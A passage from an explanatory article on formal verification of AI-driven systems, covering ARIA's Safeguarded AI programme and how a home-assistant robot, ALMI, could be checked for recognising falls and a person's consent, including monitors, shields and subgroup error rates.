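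In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop the approach. The closest working examples by 2026 are still narrow systems like those above. Clark Barrett, who co-wrote the proposal, also worked on CLIPPER, and its aircraft with 12 state variables gives a sense of how much work remains. Verifiers are improving quickly, partly because AI tools now help to write them, as they did for Vibecheck. Engineers cannot use a faster verifier to find out what a world model has left out, so the critics' main objection still stands for open-ended tasks, but the proposal is much more realistic for a robot with one job in a controlled place.

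### When a network has to recognise consent

The same methods could in principle extend the checks on human values to cover the neural networks they depend on. The revised rule for ALMI, the home assistant, requires it to call for help after a fall unless the person is responsive and does not assent. A network has to recognise whether the person has fallen, is responsive and assents.

Computing the weakest assumption would help here. ALMI's two readings, "responsive" and "assents", have four combinations, and three of them lead to the same action, a call. Confusing those three with one another doesn't change the action under this rule. Only confusing one of them with the fourth, "responsive without assent", does, so developers should concentrate their testing on recognising a refusal.

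ALMI cannot use a monitor like TaxiNet's, which can calculate where the aircraft is from its commands, because no model predicts from the robot's actions whether somebody wants an ambulance. ALMI also has no neutral action for a shield to fall back on, whereas the cart can always brake. Calling an ambulance may override a refusal, and waiting may leave an unconscious person without help. People have to decide which error is worse before they can build the shield.

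Error rates are also harder to measure. Instruments can measure an aircraft's true distance from a line, but people must decide whether someone is "distressed", and they may disagree. An average can also hide poor performance for some users, just as pooling the images hid poor performance in the dark. Suppose ALMI recognises assent correctly in 98% of answers from most users, but in only 60% from the 8% of users with slurred speech. The overall rate is 0.92 × 0.98 + 0.08 × 0.60 ≈ 0.95. A check using this figure would slightly underestimate accuracy for most users and greatly overestimate it for those with slurred speech. Checking each group separately would expose the problem, if the test data include people with slurred speech.

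When a neural network also makes the robot's decisions, a model checker has no explicit beliefs or plans to inspect. To the extent that the model of the robot's perception is right, model checking can still cover what the robot does, such as whether it calls within four minutes, but it can no longer establish that the robot acted for the right reasons.
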